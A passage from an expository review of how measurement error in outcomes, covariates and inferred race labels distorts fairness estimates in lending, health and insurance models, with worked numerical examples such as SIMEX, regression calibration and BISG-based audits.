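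The key assumption is that the proxies are related to each other only through true health need. Suppose that standardized measures of costs, chronic conditions and blood pressure have correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 with health need. The correlation between any two proxies is then the product of their correlations with health need: 0.48 for costs and conditions, 0.40 for costs and blood pressure, and 0.30 for conditions and blood pressure. An analyst observes only these three products but can use them to calculate the original correlations. For costs, the squared correlation with health need is 0.48 × 0.40/0.30 = 0.64, so the correlation is 0.8. Three proxies are enough to estimate how strongly each one is correlated with health need, without a validation sample.

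Boeschoten and colleagues fit a linear model in which the covariates predict health and health determines the proxies. An extended version lets race affect a proxy directly, so that equally ill Black and White patients may have different costs. When calculating risk scores, they set race to the same value for everyone. On the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, fixing race in this way in a model of costs alone slightly reduced the racial difference in chronic conditions at equal scores, while using several proxies largely removed it.

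The method fails if the proxies share an error. Costs and diagnoses both require contact with a doctor, so a latent variable built from them may measure the use of health care more than health. The model also cannot let race affect every proxy directly, because racial bias in all of them would look the same as a racial difference in health. At least one proxy must be free of racial bias, and the analyst has to decide which one on grounds outside the data.

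Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, use prior distributions to include such outside knowledge. A prior distribution describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before the analyst sees the data. In one application, they predict diabetes from survey answers about diagnoses. In their model, each person has an unobserved severity and has diabetes if it is above zero. A doctor diagnoses the diabetes only if the severity exceeds a higher threshold, which depends on whether the person has health insurance.

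This makes the share of missed cases vary from person to person. In a logit model with a threshold of 0.5, someone with an index of −2 has a 12% chance of diabetes and an 8% chance of a diagnosis, so doctors miss about a third of such cases. At an index of zero, the chances are 50% and 38%, so doctors miss about a quarter.

The survey alone cannot determine the threshold. A low rate of diagnosis among uninsured people might mean that they have less diabetes or that doctors miss more of it, and the model fits the answers equally well either way. Mikhaeil and colleagues use public-health research on the prevalence of diabetes to choose between these explanations. If prior knowledge is weak, they recommend repeating the analysis over a range of values for the uncertain quantities. A hospital could then see whether its decisions about uninsured patients depend on an assumption it can't support.

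They also discuss a case where adding a covariate worsens predictions of the true outcome. Heavier policing in a neighborhood leads to more arrests, even if residents with otherwise similar records are no more likely to commit crimes. A model trained on arrests will rate these residents as more dangerous. Leaving out the neighborhood helps, but in their simulations a measurement model that included it did even better.

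### A biased decision as a misrecorded one

Sometimes the only available outcome is an earlier human decision. A lender may train its software on its loan officers' past approvals, and an employer on past hiring. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) treat such a decision as an error-prone record of the decision the person deserved, given their actions, efforts and abilities. A deserved approval recorded as a refusal then counts as discrimination, and an undeserved approval counts as preferential treatment.

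Nobody observes which decisions people deserve, so the method relies on three assumptions. The first is that people with the same relevant covariates are equally likely to deserve a given decision, whatever their group. The second is that loan officers never approve undeserving applicants from the disadvantaged group or refuse deserving ones from the advantaged group. The third is that some covariate affects what people deserve but not how often officers' decisions differ from what people deserve.

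Suppose that a steady job is such a covariate, and consider applicants who are otherwise alike:

| | Disadvantaged group, approved | Advantaged group, approved |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 60% | 84% |
| No steady job | 30% | 52% |

In the disadvantaged group, officers refuse a fixed share of deserving applicants, so a steady job must double the share who deserve approval, just as it doubles the recorded approval rate. In the advantaged group, officers approve a fixed share of undeserving applicants. A steady job cuts the recorded refusal rate there from 48% to 16%, so it must also cut the share of undeserving applicants by two-thirds. Both conditions hold only if 80% of applicants with a steady job and 40% of those without one deserve approval. Officers therefore refuse 25% of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and approve 20% of undeserving applicants in the advantaged group.

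Zhang and colleagues argue that predicting the deserved decision avoids the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because an accurate prediction of a fair decision is itself fair. This is true because they assume that the deserved decision is fair. If workplace discrimination has lowered one group's incomes, the method treats those lower incomes as a legitimate reason to refuse loans.

The condition on the extra covariate is also easy to violate. Suppose that, in the disadvantaged group, officers refuse 25% of deserving applicants with steady jobs but 40% of those without. The recorded approval rate for applicants without steady jobs falls from 30% to 24%, and the same calculation now gives a refusal rate of 22% for deserving applicants with or without steady jobs. This estimate misses almost half of the discrimination against applicants without steady jobs, who face the most. Zhang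 and colleagues provide sensitivity analyses for violations of their assumptions, and a lender should run them before using the estimated rates to measure its officers' bias.

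## Errors in covariates and the group differences they create

Errors in covariates such as income make a lender's predictions somewhat less accurate, but whether to correct for them depends on what the estimate is for. In the earlier example, each extra $1,000 of true income raised repayment by $50, and random error in recorded income lowered the estimated slope to $40. An economist who wants to know how a pay rise would affect repayment needs the $50 slope, but a lender that sees only recorded incomes should use the $40 slope. Applicants whose recorded income is $10,000 above average have true incomes only about $8,000 above average, so they repay about $400 more than the average applicant. The corrected slope would lead the lender to expect $500 more.

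The same is true of classifiers. The best rule given the recorded covariates depends on P(Y = 1 | X′), which a classifier estimates when it trains on those covariates and correct outcomes, but errors in the outcomes make it estimate the wrong probability. Training on recorded covariates works only if they have the same error in use as in training. If the lender replaces self-reported incomes with payroll records, applicants who earn $10,000 above average will repay $500 more than average, but the old model will predict only $400 more.

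In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated logistic regressions in which a covariate's measurement error changed between training and use. Models whose covariate carried the same error in both settings stayed well calibrated. When the covariate became more precise after training, one model ranked people better, but their true log odds were typically 3.1 times as far from zero as the predicted ones, so a predicted probability of 60% corresponded to a true probability of 78%. When the covariate became less precise, the factor was 0.38, so a predicted 90% corresponded to a true 70%. These changes were large, with the standard deviation of the error at least halving or doubling. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* recommends simulating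 any expected change in measurement before putting a model to use.

### Equal noise, unequal losses

The best predictions can treat groups differently even when everyone's covariates carry the same amount of noise. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove this for linear regression with an unlimited sample. The differences arise because noise pulls predictions towards the overall mean.

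Suppose two groups of equal size have average incomes of $60,000 and $40,000, and income affects repayment in the same way in both. True incomes have an overall standard deviation of $20,000 and errors have one of $10,000, as before. The reliability r, which is the share of the variance in recorded income that comes from true income, is then 0.8. For a recorded income x, the fitted line predicts the repayment of someone who earns

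μ + r(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean of $50,000. Errors average out within each group, so the average prediction for a group with mean income μg corresponds to an income of μ + r(μg − μ). This falls short of the group's true mean by

(1 − r)(μg − μ).

For group 1, the shortfall is 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,000 of income, so on average the lender underestimates group 1's repayments by $100 and overestimates group 0's by $100. Khani and Liang call this $200 difference a statistical loss discrepancy.

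If the lender adds group membership to the regression, each group gets its own intercept, and noise pulls predictions towards the group's own mean. The average error is then zero in both groups, but applicants with the same true income get different predictions on average. Reliability within groups is only 0.75, because group membership explains some of the variation in true income but none of the noise. For an applicant who truly earns $50,000, the average prediction corresponds to an income of $52,500 in group 1 and $47,500 in group 0. The lender expects $250 more from the applicant in group 1, although group membership has no effect on repayment. Khani and Liang call this a counterfactual loss discrepancy. Economists have described the same mechanism as statistical discrimination since the 1970s.

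The table compares these rules with one that applies the true slope of $50 to recorded income. The typical error is the root mean squared error, assuming that income alone determines repayment.

| Prediction rule | Average error, group 1 | Average error, group 0 | Gap between equally paid members of the two groups | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded income only | $100 too low | $100 too high | 0 | $447 |
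| Recorded income and group | 0 | 0 | $250 | $433 |
| Recorded income with the true slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | $500 |

Using group membership reduces prediction error by only $14 here, a small gain given that it makes predictions for equally paid people differ by $250. Using the true slope removes both discrepancies, because the only remaining error is the noise, which is the same for everyone. Khani and Liang do not consider this rule, since they study the most accurate linear predictor. The rule increases prediction error by $53 and makes predictions too extreme, so it suits a lender only if equal treatment matters more to them than these drawbacks.

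When the loss is the squared error, differences in spread and group size matter too. With one covariate and without group membership, let b = (1 − r)β, where β is the true slope. The difference in mean squared error between groups 1 and 0 is

b²(V1 − V0) − (s1 − s0)·b²(μ1 − μ0)²,

where V is the variance of true income within a group and s is the group's share of the population. The second term is zero if the groups are equally large. If group 0 makes up only a fifth of applicants, the overall mean moves towards group 1, and the lender overestimates group 0's repayments by $172 on average while underestimating group 1's by only $43.

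Khani and Liang study predicted amounts, but the noise also affects yes-or-no decisions. Suppose incomes and errors follow a normal distribution within each group, and an applicant repays exactly when their true income is above $50,000. The most accurate rule that doesn't use group membership is to approve everyone with a recorded income above $50,000. This rule approves 88% of repayers in group 1 but 79% in group 0, and 21% of defaulters in group 1 but 12% in group 0. Repayers in group 0 tend to earn only slightly more than $50,000, so noise more often moves their recorded incomes below the cutoff. The rule therefore disadvantages group 0, even though the linear model overestimated its repayments.

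Adding group membership would widen both gaps, because the most accurate cutoffs on recorded income would then be $46,667 for group 1 and $53,333 for group 0. A lender that adds group membership to remove the difference in average errors would therefore move further from equalized odds.

The discrepancies also respond differently to social change. If group 0's average income rose to $60,000, the model without group membership would immediately have equal average errors in the two groups. The model with group membership would still make lower predictions for group 0 until new data outweighed the old. After nine new batches of data, each as large as the original, about a tenth of the gap would remain.

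Khani and Liang tested their theory by adding noise to the covariates in three real datasets, covering crime rates in US communities, the grades of law students and the grades of secondary-school pupils. When the model left out group membership, the gap in average errors between groups grew with the noise in every comparison except that between male and female law students, whose average grades were almost identical. The gap in squared errors grew in the crime data. It also grew between white and non-white law students, 86% of whom were white, but only when the model left out race. These results agree with the algebra even though the real relationships are not exactly linear. Khani and Liang added the noise themselves, so we can't use the results to estimate how much of the gap in any existing system comes from covariate error.

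### False effects of other variables

The $250 coefficient on group membership is also a problem for economists, because it looks like a real effect. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, simulated a similar case in which willingness to take risks affects both gambling and dangerous sports, but gambling has no effect on sports. When the regression controls for a perfect measure of that willingness, the estimated effect of gambling is zero. The estimate rises to 0.16 when noise makes up 30% of the measure's variance, and to 0.26 at 50%. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 does not reduce these estimates, but it makes them look more certain.

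Gillen and colleagues used data on Caltech students to revisit a well-known finding that women are less willing than men to enter competitions, even after controlling for risk attitudes and overconfidence. The data included several measures of each trait. When they controlled for all of these measures, the effect of gender was no longer statistically significant. An audit of lending that controls for a single noisy measure of income could similarly find a racial difference because the measure only partly controls for income.

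Such noise may be common. Pancost and Schaller (2021), in *Measuring Measurement Error*, examined 2,552 regressions from 323 papers in leading economics and finance journals and estimated that noise accounts for over 30% of the variation in the average regressor.

### Recovering the true slope

The standard econometric remedy is an instrument, a variable that is related to the true covariate but not to its measurement error or to other influences on the outcome. A second measurement can serve as an instrument if its error is independent of the first. Suppose the lender has recorded income X′ from an application form and X″ from a tax return. The instrumental-variables estimate of the slope is

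cov(X″, Y) / cov(X″, X′).

Independent errors do not contribute to either covariance. With incomes in thousands of dollars, the numerator is 50 × 400 = 20,000 and the denominator is the variance of true income, 400, so the estimate is $50, compared with $40 from ordinary least squares. But if half of the error variance comes from a mistake that appears in both documents, the denominator rises to 450 and the estimate falls to $44. Gillen and colleagues use each measurement as an instrument for the other and combine the results, which uses the data more fully.

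An instrument only weakly related to the true covariate gives imprecise estimates. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, show that ordinary least squares can be the better choice when only a few records are wrong. In theory, it is better in large samples if the number of wrong records grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size, which is 100 for a sample of 10,000. Using an instrument correlated at 0.5 with the true covariate would then quadruple the variance while barely reducing bias. In their study of body mass index and income, self-reported and measured weight gave nearly identical results, while most instrumental-variables estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant. These findings do not justify ignoring errors that affect everyone.

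Regression calibration instead uses an estimate of the error variance. In its simplest form, it divides the uncorrected slope by the reliability, here $40/0.8 = $50. With other covariates in the model, it uses the reliability that remains after accounting for them, such as the 0.75 within groups. An equivalent method replaces each recorded income with the expected true income and then runs the regression. The slope on this new variable is $50, but the predictions for applicants don't change, so the lender's group discrepancies don't either. To remove them, the lender has to apply the $50 to recorded income, as in the last row of the table, or reduce the noise. Averaging two independent measurements would halve the error variance and shrink the $200 discrepancy to $111.

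Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, also needs the error variance. The analyst adds more noise to the recorded covariate, re-estimates the slope many times at each noise level and averages the results. A curve through these averages then shows what the slope would be with no noise at all. In a large sample, the lender would see:

| Added error variance, as a multiple of the original | Estimated slope |
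|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 |
| 0.5 | $36.36 |
| 1 | $33.33 |
| 1.5 | $30.77 |
| 2 | $28.57 |

Removing the original error corresponds to a multiple of −1. At −1, a quadratic curve fitted to the five points gives $48.50 and a straight line gives $45.20, compared with the true value of $50. The choice of curve matters more when the data are noisier. If the error variance equaled the variance of true income, the uncorrected slope would be $25 and the quadratic would raise it only to $37.

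Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, found the same weakness in simulations, where the median bias was −19% for SIMEX and less than 1% for regression calibration. They also applied both methods to the relationship between blood pressure and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in pregnant women. Four readings per woman suggested a reliability of about 0.6. An extra 10 mmHg of blood pressure was associated with 1.18 μmol/L more creatinine before correction, 2.04 after regression calibration and 1.67 after SIMEX. The 95% confidence interval for regression calibration was 0.22 to 4.23, about twice as wide as the uncorrected one.

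SIMEX is still useful for models with no simple formula for the bias, because the analyst only needs to be able to add noise and refit the model. It is less clear which correction works best when the true relationship is a curve. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* sets out a blinded comparison to test this.

### Covariates that a machine has guessed

Researchers increasingly use machine learning to turn text and images into covariates. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, show that treating these variables as ordinary data biases estimates and invalidates confidence intervals. They propose either subtracting an estimate of the bias or estimating the variables and the regression together by maximum likelihood.

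In *Smiles in Profiles*, Athey, Karlan and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to label smiles in borrowers' photos from 420,908 fundraising campaigns on Kiva, a charity that lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. After adjusting for many other characteristics, they estimated that a smile raised funding by $12.30 a day. They then had people label a sample of 2,300 photos. If those labels are treated as correct, the network detected a smile in 26% of unsmiling faces and missed 29% of smiles. A version of SIMEX that flips additional labels at these rates raised the estimate to $34.80 a day.

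The formula for misclassified groups offers a rough check. Given the share of smiles in the audited sample, about 38% of the "smiling" labels and 19% of the "not smiling" labels would be wrong. The recorded difference would then be 43% of the true one, implying an effect of about $29. Controls make attenuation worse, so $34.80 is plausible. For the network's "male" label, however, SIMEX changed the estimate from −$9.90 to −$50, while the same rough check gives −$18. As Athey and colleagues added noise, this estimate shrank and then changed sign, and they advise caution about the corrected figure.

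The audit's error rates, which the smile correction uses, are also inconsistent with the network's labels. The network labeled 77% of women and 33% of men as smiling, but at those error rates it could label at most 71% of any group as smiling, even if everyone smiled. Either its error rates differ between women and men, or the audited photos are not typical, since Athey and colleagues left out the third of them that annotators were unsure about. Either explanation casts doubt on the correction, which assumes a single pair of error rates. In randomized experiments with artificial photos, Athey and colleagues found that people preferred smiling borrowers, which supports the direction of the effect but not its corrected size in dollars.

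### Records that are complete only for the poor

Government data often under-report some people's use of services, which is more damaging than random noise. A US county may have records of mental health treatment paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but not of treatment paid for privately. Its data then show zero treatments both for a privately insured patient and for someone who was never treated. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, study this problem for models that select the people at highest predicted risk.

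Under-reporting a covariate shrinks its weight during training and shifts weight to covariates correlated with it. When the model is in use, under-reporting also removes information about particular people. If all the covariates raise risk and are positively correlated, the predictions for the under-reported group cluster near their average. Few then exceed a high threshold, so the model selects too few people from that group and too many from the group with complete records.

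The opposite can happen if the covariates offset each other. For example, visits to a pediatrician and visits to an adult doctor both indicate poor health, but people who have many of one have few of the other. Akpinar and colleagues assume that the covariates are normally distributed, with the same distribution in both groups. They show that a high threshold then selects too many people from the under-reported group if predictions vary more without the affected covariate than with it.

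This reversal seemed uncommon in their experiments. When they set some values of education or working hours to zero for one group in census data, the model selected fewer people from that group. The same happened with prior convictions in the COMPAS data. They also trained a model on a county's birth records to predict which children protective services would remove from their families. Deleting the remaining mental and behavioral health data for families without Medicaid made the model select Medicaid families about 10% more often. The original records were probably already incomplete, so the full effect of under-reporting may be larger.

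Dropping the affected covariate is not a reliable fix. In the birth data, it reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families and made the model select more Black families at low overall selection rates. Recovering the true coefficients was not enough either. In the COMPAS data, Akpinar and colleagues recovered them by training a model only on people with at least one recorded prior conviction, but the disparity increased because the model put full weight on a covariate that was wrongly zero for many members of one group. In our lender example, the true slope helped only because the errors in the covariate averaged zero.

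Akpinar and colleagues therefore correct both training and prediction. If m is the share of values that the records capture, the corrected training loss is

(1/m) × loss on the recorded data − ((1 − m)/m) × loss with the covariate set to zero.

The second term cancels the expected contribution of the missing values, much as Natarajan and colleagues' loss does for wrong outcomes. For prediction, the method replaces each recorded zero with the average true value among people with a recorded zero. Suppose 40% of a group have recorded treatments, averaging three each, and m is 60%. The recorded average across the group is 1.2 treatments per person, and dividing by m gives a true average of 1.2/0.6 = 2. The missing 0.8 belongs to the 60% of the group with a recorded zero, so their true average is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33.

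With outcomes generated from the COMPAS data, the two corrections reduced the disparity considerably without making predictions less accurate. Both need m for each group, which Akpinar and colleagues estimate from the recorded data by assuming that values go missing at random within groups. This assumption would fail if, for example, privately insured people with serious conditions were more likely to have used public services.

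### Comparing like with like when income is noisy

An auditor may want to compare groups' approval rates only among applicants with similar incomes. Let v = 1 denote a truly high income and v̂ = 1 a recorded high income. The auditor wants the gap between groups' approval rates among applicants with v = 1 but can only calculate it among those with v̂ = 1. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) derives limits on the resulting error, assuming that group membership is recorded correctly.

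The limits depend on precision (the share of people recorded as having high incomes who truly do) and recall (the share of people with truly high incomes who are recorded as having them). If both are at least 1 − γ in each group, the measured gap is within 2γ of the true one. With precision and recall of 90%, the audit could be wrong by up to 20 percentage points, which is too much for most purposes. If the lender's decisions depend on true income only through recorded income and group, recall alone determines the limit.

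The same result applies to errors in outcomes, with true repayment in place of high income. In the earlier example with 10% of outcomes flipped, precision was 93% in one group and 86% in the other, and recall was 90% in both. The limit on the error in the gap between true positive rates is then 29 points, and the actual error was 7.4 points. In simulations, Prost and colleagues found that 95% of errors were below about half the limit.

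An auditor can get a tighter limit by assuming that some of the mistakes cancel out. People whom the records wrongly include may have similar approval rates to those they wrongly leave out, with a difference of at most e1. Or the two groups may have the same pattern of approval rates across correct and incorrect records, apart from a constant gap, to within e2. Let d be the largest difference between precision and recall within a group, and k the largest difference in either measure between the groups. The error is then at most

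2·min(γ, d, k) + e2(2γ + d) + e1·k.

If γ is 10%, d and k are both 2%, and e1 and e2 are both 20%, the limit falls from 20 to 8.8 points.

Prost and colleagues write d instead of k in the last term, but their proof doesn't support this. Suppose precision and recall are both 85% in one group and 95% in the other, and e2 is zero. Then d is zero, so by their formula the audit is exact. But if e1 is 20%, the wrongly included and wrongly excluded people can shift the measured approval rate by 3 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, so the measured gap can be wrong by 2 points.

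## Measuring disparities when group membership is uncertain

The limits that Prost and colleagues derived assume that the auditor knows every applicant's group. Often the auditor has to infer race from names and addresses, and even where officials record it, they make mistakes. Random mistakes shrink the measured gap between two groups by a predictable amount. Errors in inferred labels can also enlarge it, because they depend on where people live, as do many lending decisions.

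### How much random mislabeling hides

Let m1 and m0 be the true approval rates of groups 1 and 0. A share c1 of the people recorded in group 1 truly belong to group 0. If the decision is independent of the recorded group given the true group, the lender approves these people at group 0's usual rate. The recorded approval rates are then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A′ = 1) = (1 − c1)·m1 + c1·m0

P(Ŷ = 1 | A′ = 0) = (1 − c0)·m0 + c0·m1.

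Subtracting the second line from the first gives the formula from the earlier two-group example:

recorded gap = (1 − c1 − c0) × true gap.

The contamination rates c1 and c0 depend on group sizes as well as label accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to group 1 and that the records mislabel 10% of each group. Group 1 loses 10 members and gains 90 people from group 0, so half of the 180 people recorded in it don't belong there. Of the 820 people recorded in group 0, 10 belong to group 1. The recorded gap is therefore 1 − 0.5 − 0.012 = 49% of the true one. If the groups were equal in size, the same error rates would leave 80% of it. Errors in outcomes, by contrast, shrink a repayment gap by the factor J regardless of group size.

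*Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) found that child protection investigators record a race that differs from the self-reported one for 8–9% of Black and White children. The study estimates that this misclassification hides about 24% of the disparity in foster care placement between Black and White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. By the formula above, error rates of 8.5% in each direction would hide 17% of the disparity if the two groups were equally large, and 25% if a quarter of the children were Black. Random errors alone could therefore hide as much of the disparity as the study estimates.

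Economists know the formula from regressions on yes-or-no variables such as union membership. Regressing approval on the recorded group gives the recorded gap. Aigner showed in 1973 that this understates the true gap, because it equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − c1 − c0. Aigner's correction divides the recorded gap by this factor, so the analyst has to know both contamination rates, c1 and c0.

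Bollinger (1996) derived bounds on the true gap between groups without requiring known misclassification rates. If the labels are better than chance, the true gap is at least as large as the recorded one, and the variance of the outcome limits how much larger it can be. For yes-or-no decisions, the upper bound may be useless. For example, recorded approval rates of 58% and 42% are consistent with a true gap of 16 points if the labels are perfect. They are also consistent with a true gap of 100 points, in which a lender approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, if 42% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other.

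Mahajan (2006) recovers the exact gap using another variable, V. V must be related to the true group but, given the true group, unrelated to both the labeling errors and the decision. A second label from an independent source might qualify. At each of two values of V, the auditor observes the share of people recorded in group 1, the approval rate, and the share of people who are both approved and recorded in group 1. These six numbers determine six unknowns: the labeling error rate for each true group, the approval rate for each true group, and the true share of group 1 at each value of V.

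Using V as an ordinary instrument, the way a lender could use a second record of income, gives the wrong answer because errors in a yes-or-no label are never independent of the truth. The instrumental-variables estimate equals the true gap divided by the Youden index of the labels. If the true gap is 20 points, the groups are equally large and the error rate is 10%, ordinary regression gives 16 points and the instrument gives 25.

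All three methods assume that labeling errors are independent of the decision within each true group. This is plausible for clerical errors, but much less so for labels inferred from an address.

### Why auditors infer race

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids racial discrimination in lending. Mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' race, but the regulation that implements the Act generally bars lenders from asking about race on applications for car loans, credit cards and other non-mortgage products. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, therefore inferred race with BISG. Its analysis supported a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank in 2013, and cases against Honda's and Toyota's lending arms and Fifth Third Bank followed. Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science."

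The federal government has since moved away from such cases. In April 2025, an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact claims from its lending regulation.

State insurance regulators have moved in the other direction, as Xin, Hooker and Huang describe in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. A 2021 Colorado law makes insurers responsible for testing their use of outside consumer data. Under a 2023 draft rule, life insurers would infer each applicant's race from first name, surname and address, then regress approvals and premiums on the inferred race every year. A statistically significant difference above a set threshold would trigger a search for the data responsible.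 In 2024, New York's insurance regulator told insurers that they may infer race with accepted statistical methods and that it doesn't expect them to collect race data.

### From a name and an address to a probability

BISG starts with the racial composition of everyone who has a given surname, then adjusts it for the area. The formula is

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race),

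where P(area | race) is the share of that race's national population that lives in the area. The analyst divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

Here is an invented example for an applicant named Jones who lives in a mostly Black area with 4,000 residents:

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Jones | 55% | 38% | 7% |
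| Residents of the area | 1,000 | 2,800 | 200 |
| National population | 200 million | 40 million | 90 million |
| Residents of the area per million nationally | 5 | 70 | 2.2 |
| First row × fourth row | 2.75 | 26.6 | 0.16 |
| BISG probability | 9.3% | 90.2% | 0.5% |

This applicant is more likely to be White than Black based on surname alone, but has a 70% probability of being Black based on area alone. Combining surname and area raises that probability to 90%. The combined probability would be 16% if the applicant instead lived in an area with 3,600 White residents, 200 Black residents and 200 others.

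The multiplication is valid only if surname and area are independent within each race. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. The extended version in Colorado's draft adds first names and assumes that they, too, are independent of surname and area within each race.

### Likeliest group or weighted average

An auditor can use these probabilities in two obvious ways. One is to assign each person to the most likely group, sometimes dropping people whose highest probability doesn't exceed a threshold. The other is to count each person partly towards each group, so that someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group 1 counts as 0.7 of a member of group 1 and 0.3 of a member of group 0. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method misestimates disparities.

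Two hypothetical neighborhoods have 100 applicants each. In the richer one, 70 applicants belong to group 1 and 30 to group 0, and in the poorer one the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows these shares and where each applicant lives. The first two policies below come from Chen and colleagues, and the other two use the same neighborhoods.

| What the lender's approvals depend on | Richer area: groups 1 and 0 | Poorer area: groups 1 and 0 | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
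|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area only | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Area, with a preference for group 0 | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Area, with a preference for group 1 | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Group only | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

In the first row, the likeliest-group method labels everyone in the richer area as group 1 and everyone in the poorer area as group 0. This moves 30 successful applicants out of group 0 and 30 unsuccessful ones out of group 1. Because the labeling errors depend on the decision, the contamination formula fails, and the measured gap is 100 points instead of 40. In the last row, each group has the same approval rate in both areas. The formula then holds with contamination rates of 30%, and it correctly predicts a measured gap of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

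The error of the weighted method has a simple form. In a large sample,

weighted gap = true gap − E[cov(Ŷ, A | Z)] / (P(A = 1)·P(A = 0)),

where Z stands for whatever the auditor used to infer the group. The covariance is positive if members of group 1 do better than members of group 0 with the same names and addresses. Weighting then understates the gap, and it does so most when the lender discriminates directly, as in the last row. It overstates the gap if the lender favors group 0 within neighborhoods. It is exact if decisions don't depend on the true group once we know Z, which holds when an algorithm makes them and Z includes all of its inputs.

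Assigning each person to their most likely group can bias the estimated disparity in two opposing directions. Differences between areas inflate the estimate, because people in areas dominated by the advantaged group tend to be richer and be approved more often. A preference for group 1 within areas reduces the estimate.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race, using only the applicant's census tract as a proxy for race. Assigning applicants to their most likely group gave accurate approval rates for White applicants but understated those for Black and Hispanic applicants, so it exaggerated the gaps. The weighted method understated the gaps. Raising the threshold for a label from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The lower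 threshold did better only because the two sources of bias happened to cancel more closely, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this cancellation.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

Regulators usually want a regression that controls for legitimate rating factors, such as age, instead of a simple gap between groups. Xin and colleagues show that inferred race causes a similar problem in these regressions. Without controls, the coefficient for each inferred group is an average of the true groups' coefficients, weighted by each true group's share of the people assigned to the inferred group.

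They tested this on 1,851,858 North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes. The voter file records each person's race, and an algorithm predicted it from first name, surname and ZIP code. Among voters labeled Black, 73.9% were Black and 21.6% were White. Among voters labeled White, 86.1% were White and 10.7% were Black. The 73.9% and 86.1% figures are the shares of Black and White labels that were correct, although the paper presents them as the accuracy for Black and White voters. Of the voters who were Black, the algorithm labeled only 64.7% correctly and labeled 32.3% White.

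Each voter's premium is the average monthly price quoted for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. The table gives the difference from White voters in dollars a month. "Mixing alone" is the difference that inferred race would produce if its errors were unrelated to premiums within each true group. The controls are age, sex, and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

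| Group | True race | Mixing alone | Inferred race | True race, with controls | Inferred race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

The confusion matrix reproduces the second column. Averaging the true differences over everyone labeled Black gives $2.08, because the White voters among them lower the average. Averaging over everyone labeled White gives $0.37, because that group includes many Black voters. The gap between these averages is $1.71, about a third less than the true $2.66.

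Yet the regression on inferred race gives $3.42, about 29% more than the truth. The algorithm tends to assign people to groups that are common in their ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code has above the number expected at the statewide rate, the number of "Black" labels minus the number of Black voters rises by about 22. (The paper defines this difference the other way round, but its reported averages match labels minus voters.) If premiums are higher in areas with more Black residents, White people mislabeled "Black" in those areas have high premiums, while Black people mislabeled "White" in whiter areas have low ones. This is a milder form of the pattern in the first row of the neighborhood example. Xin and colleagues found that the remaining labeling errors were correlated with the unexplained part of premiums even after they controlled for the ZIP code's racial composition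 and economic conditions.

The data make this result more likely, because the premiums can differ between races only through ZIP code, age and sex. If a lender used each applicant's credit record, outcomes could differ more by race within an area, and inferred race tends to hide those differences. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies in which inferred race exaggerated disparities and a study of loan approvals in which it understated them. They also prove that mislabeling always shrinks the overall variation between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabeled in each direction. They describe the errors between Black and White voters as roughly balanced, but the algorithm labeled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black.

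### What a label throws away

A third way to use BISG probabilities is to regress the decision on the probability. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, explains why this can avoid attenuation. If the probabilities are right, true membership varies around them. This is Berkson error, which does not bias a slope. In the fourth row of the neighborhood example, the lender approves 54% of applicants in the area where the probability of group 1 is 0.7, and 46% in the area where it is 0.3. The slope is 8/0.4 = 20 points, which equals the true gap.

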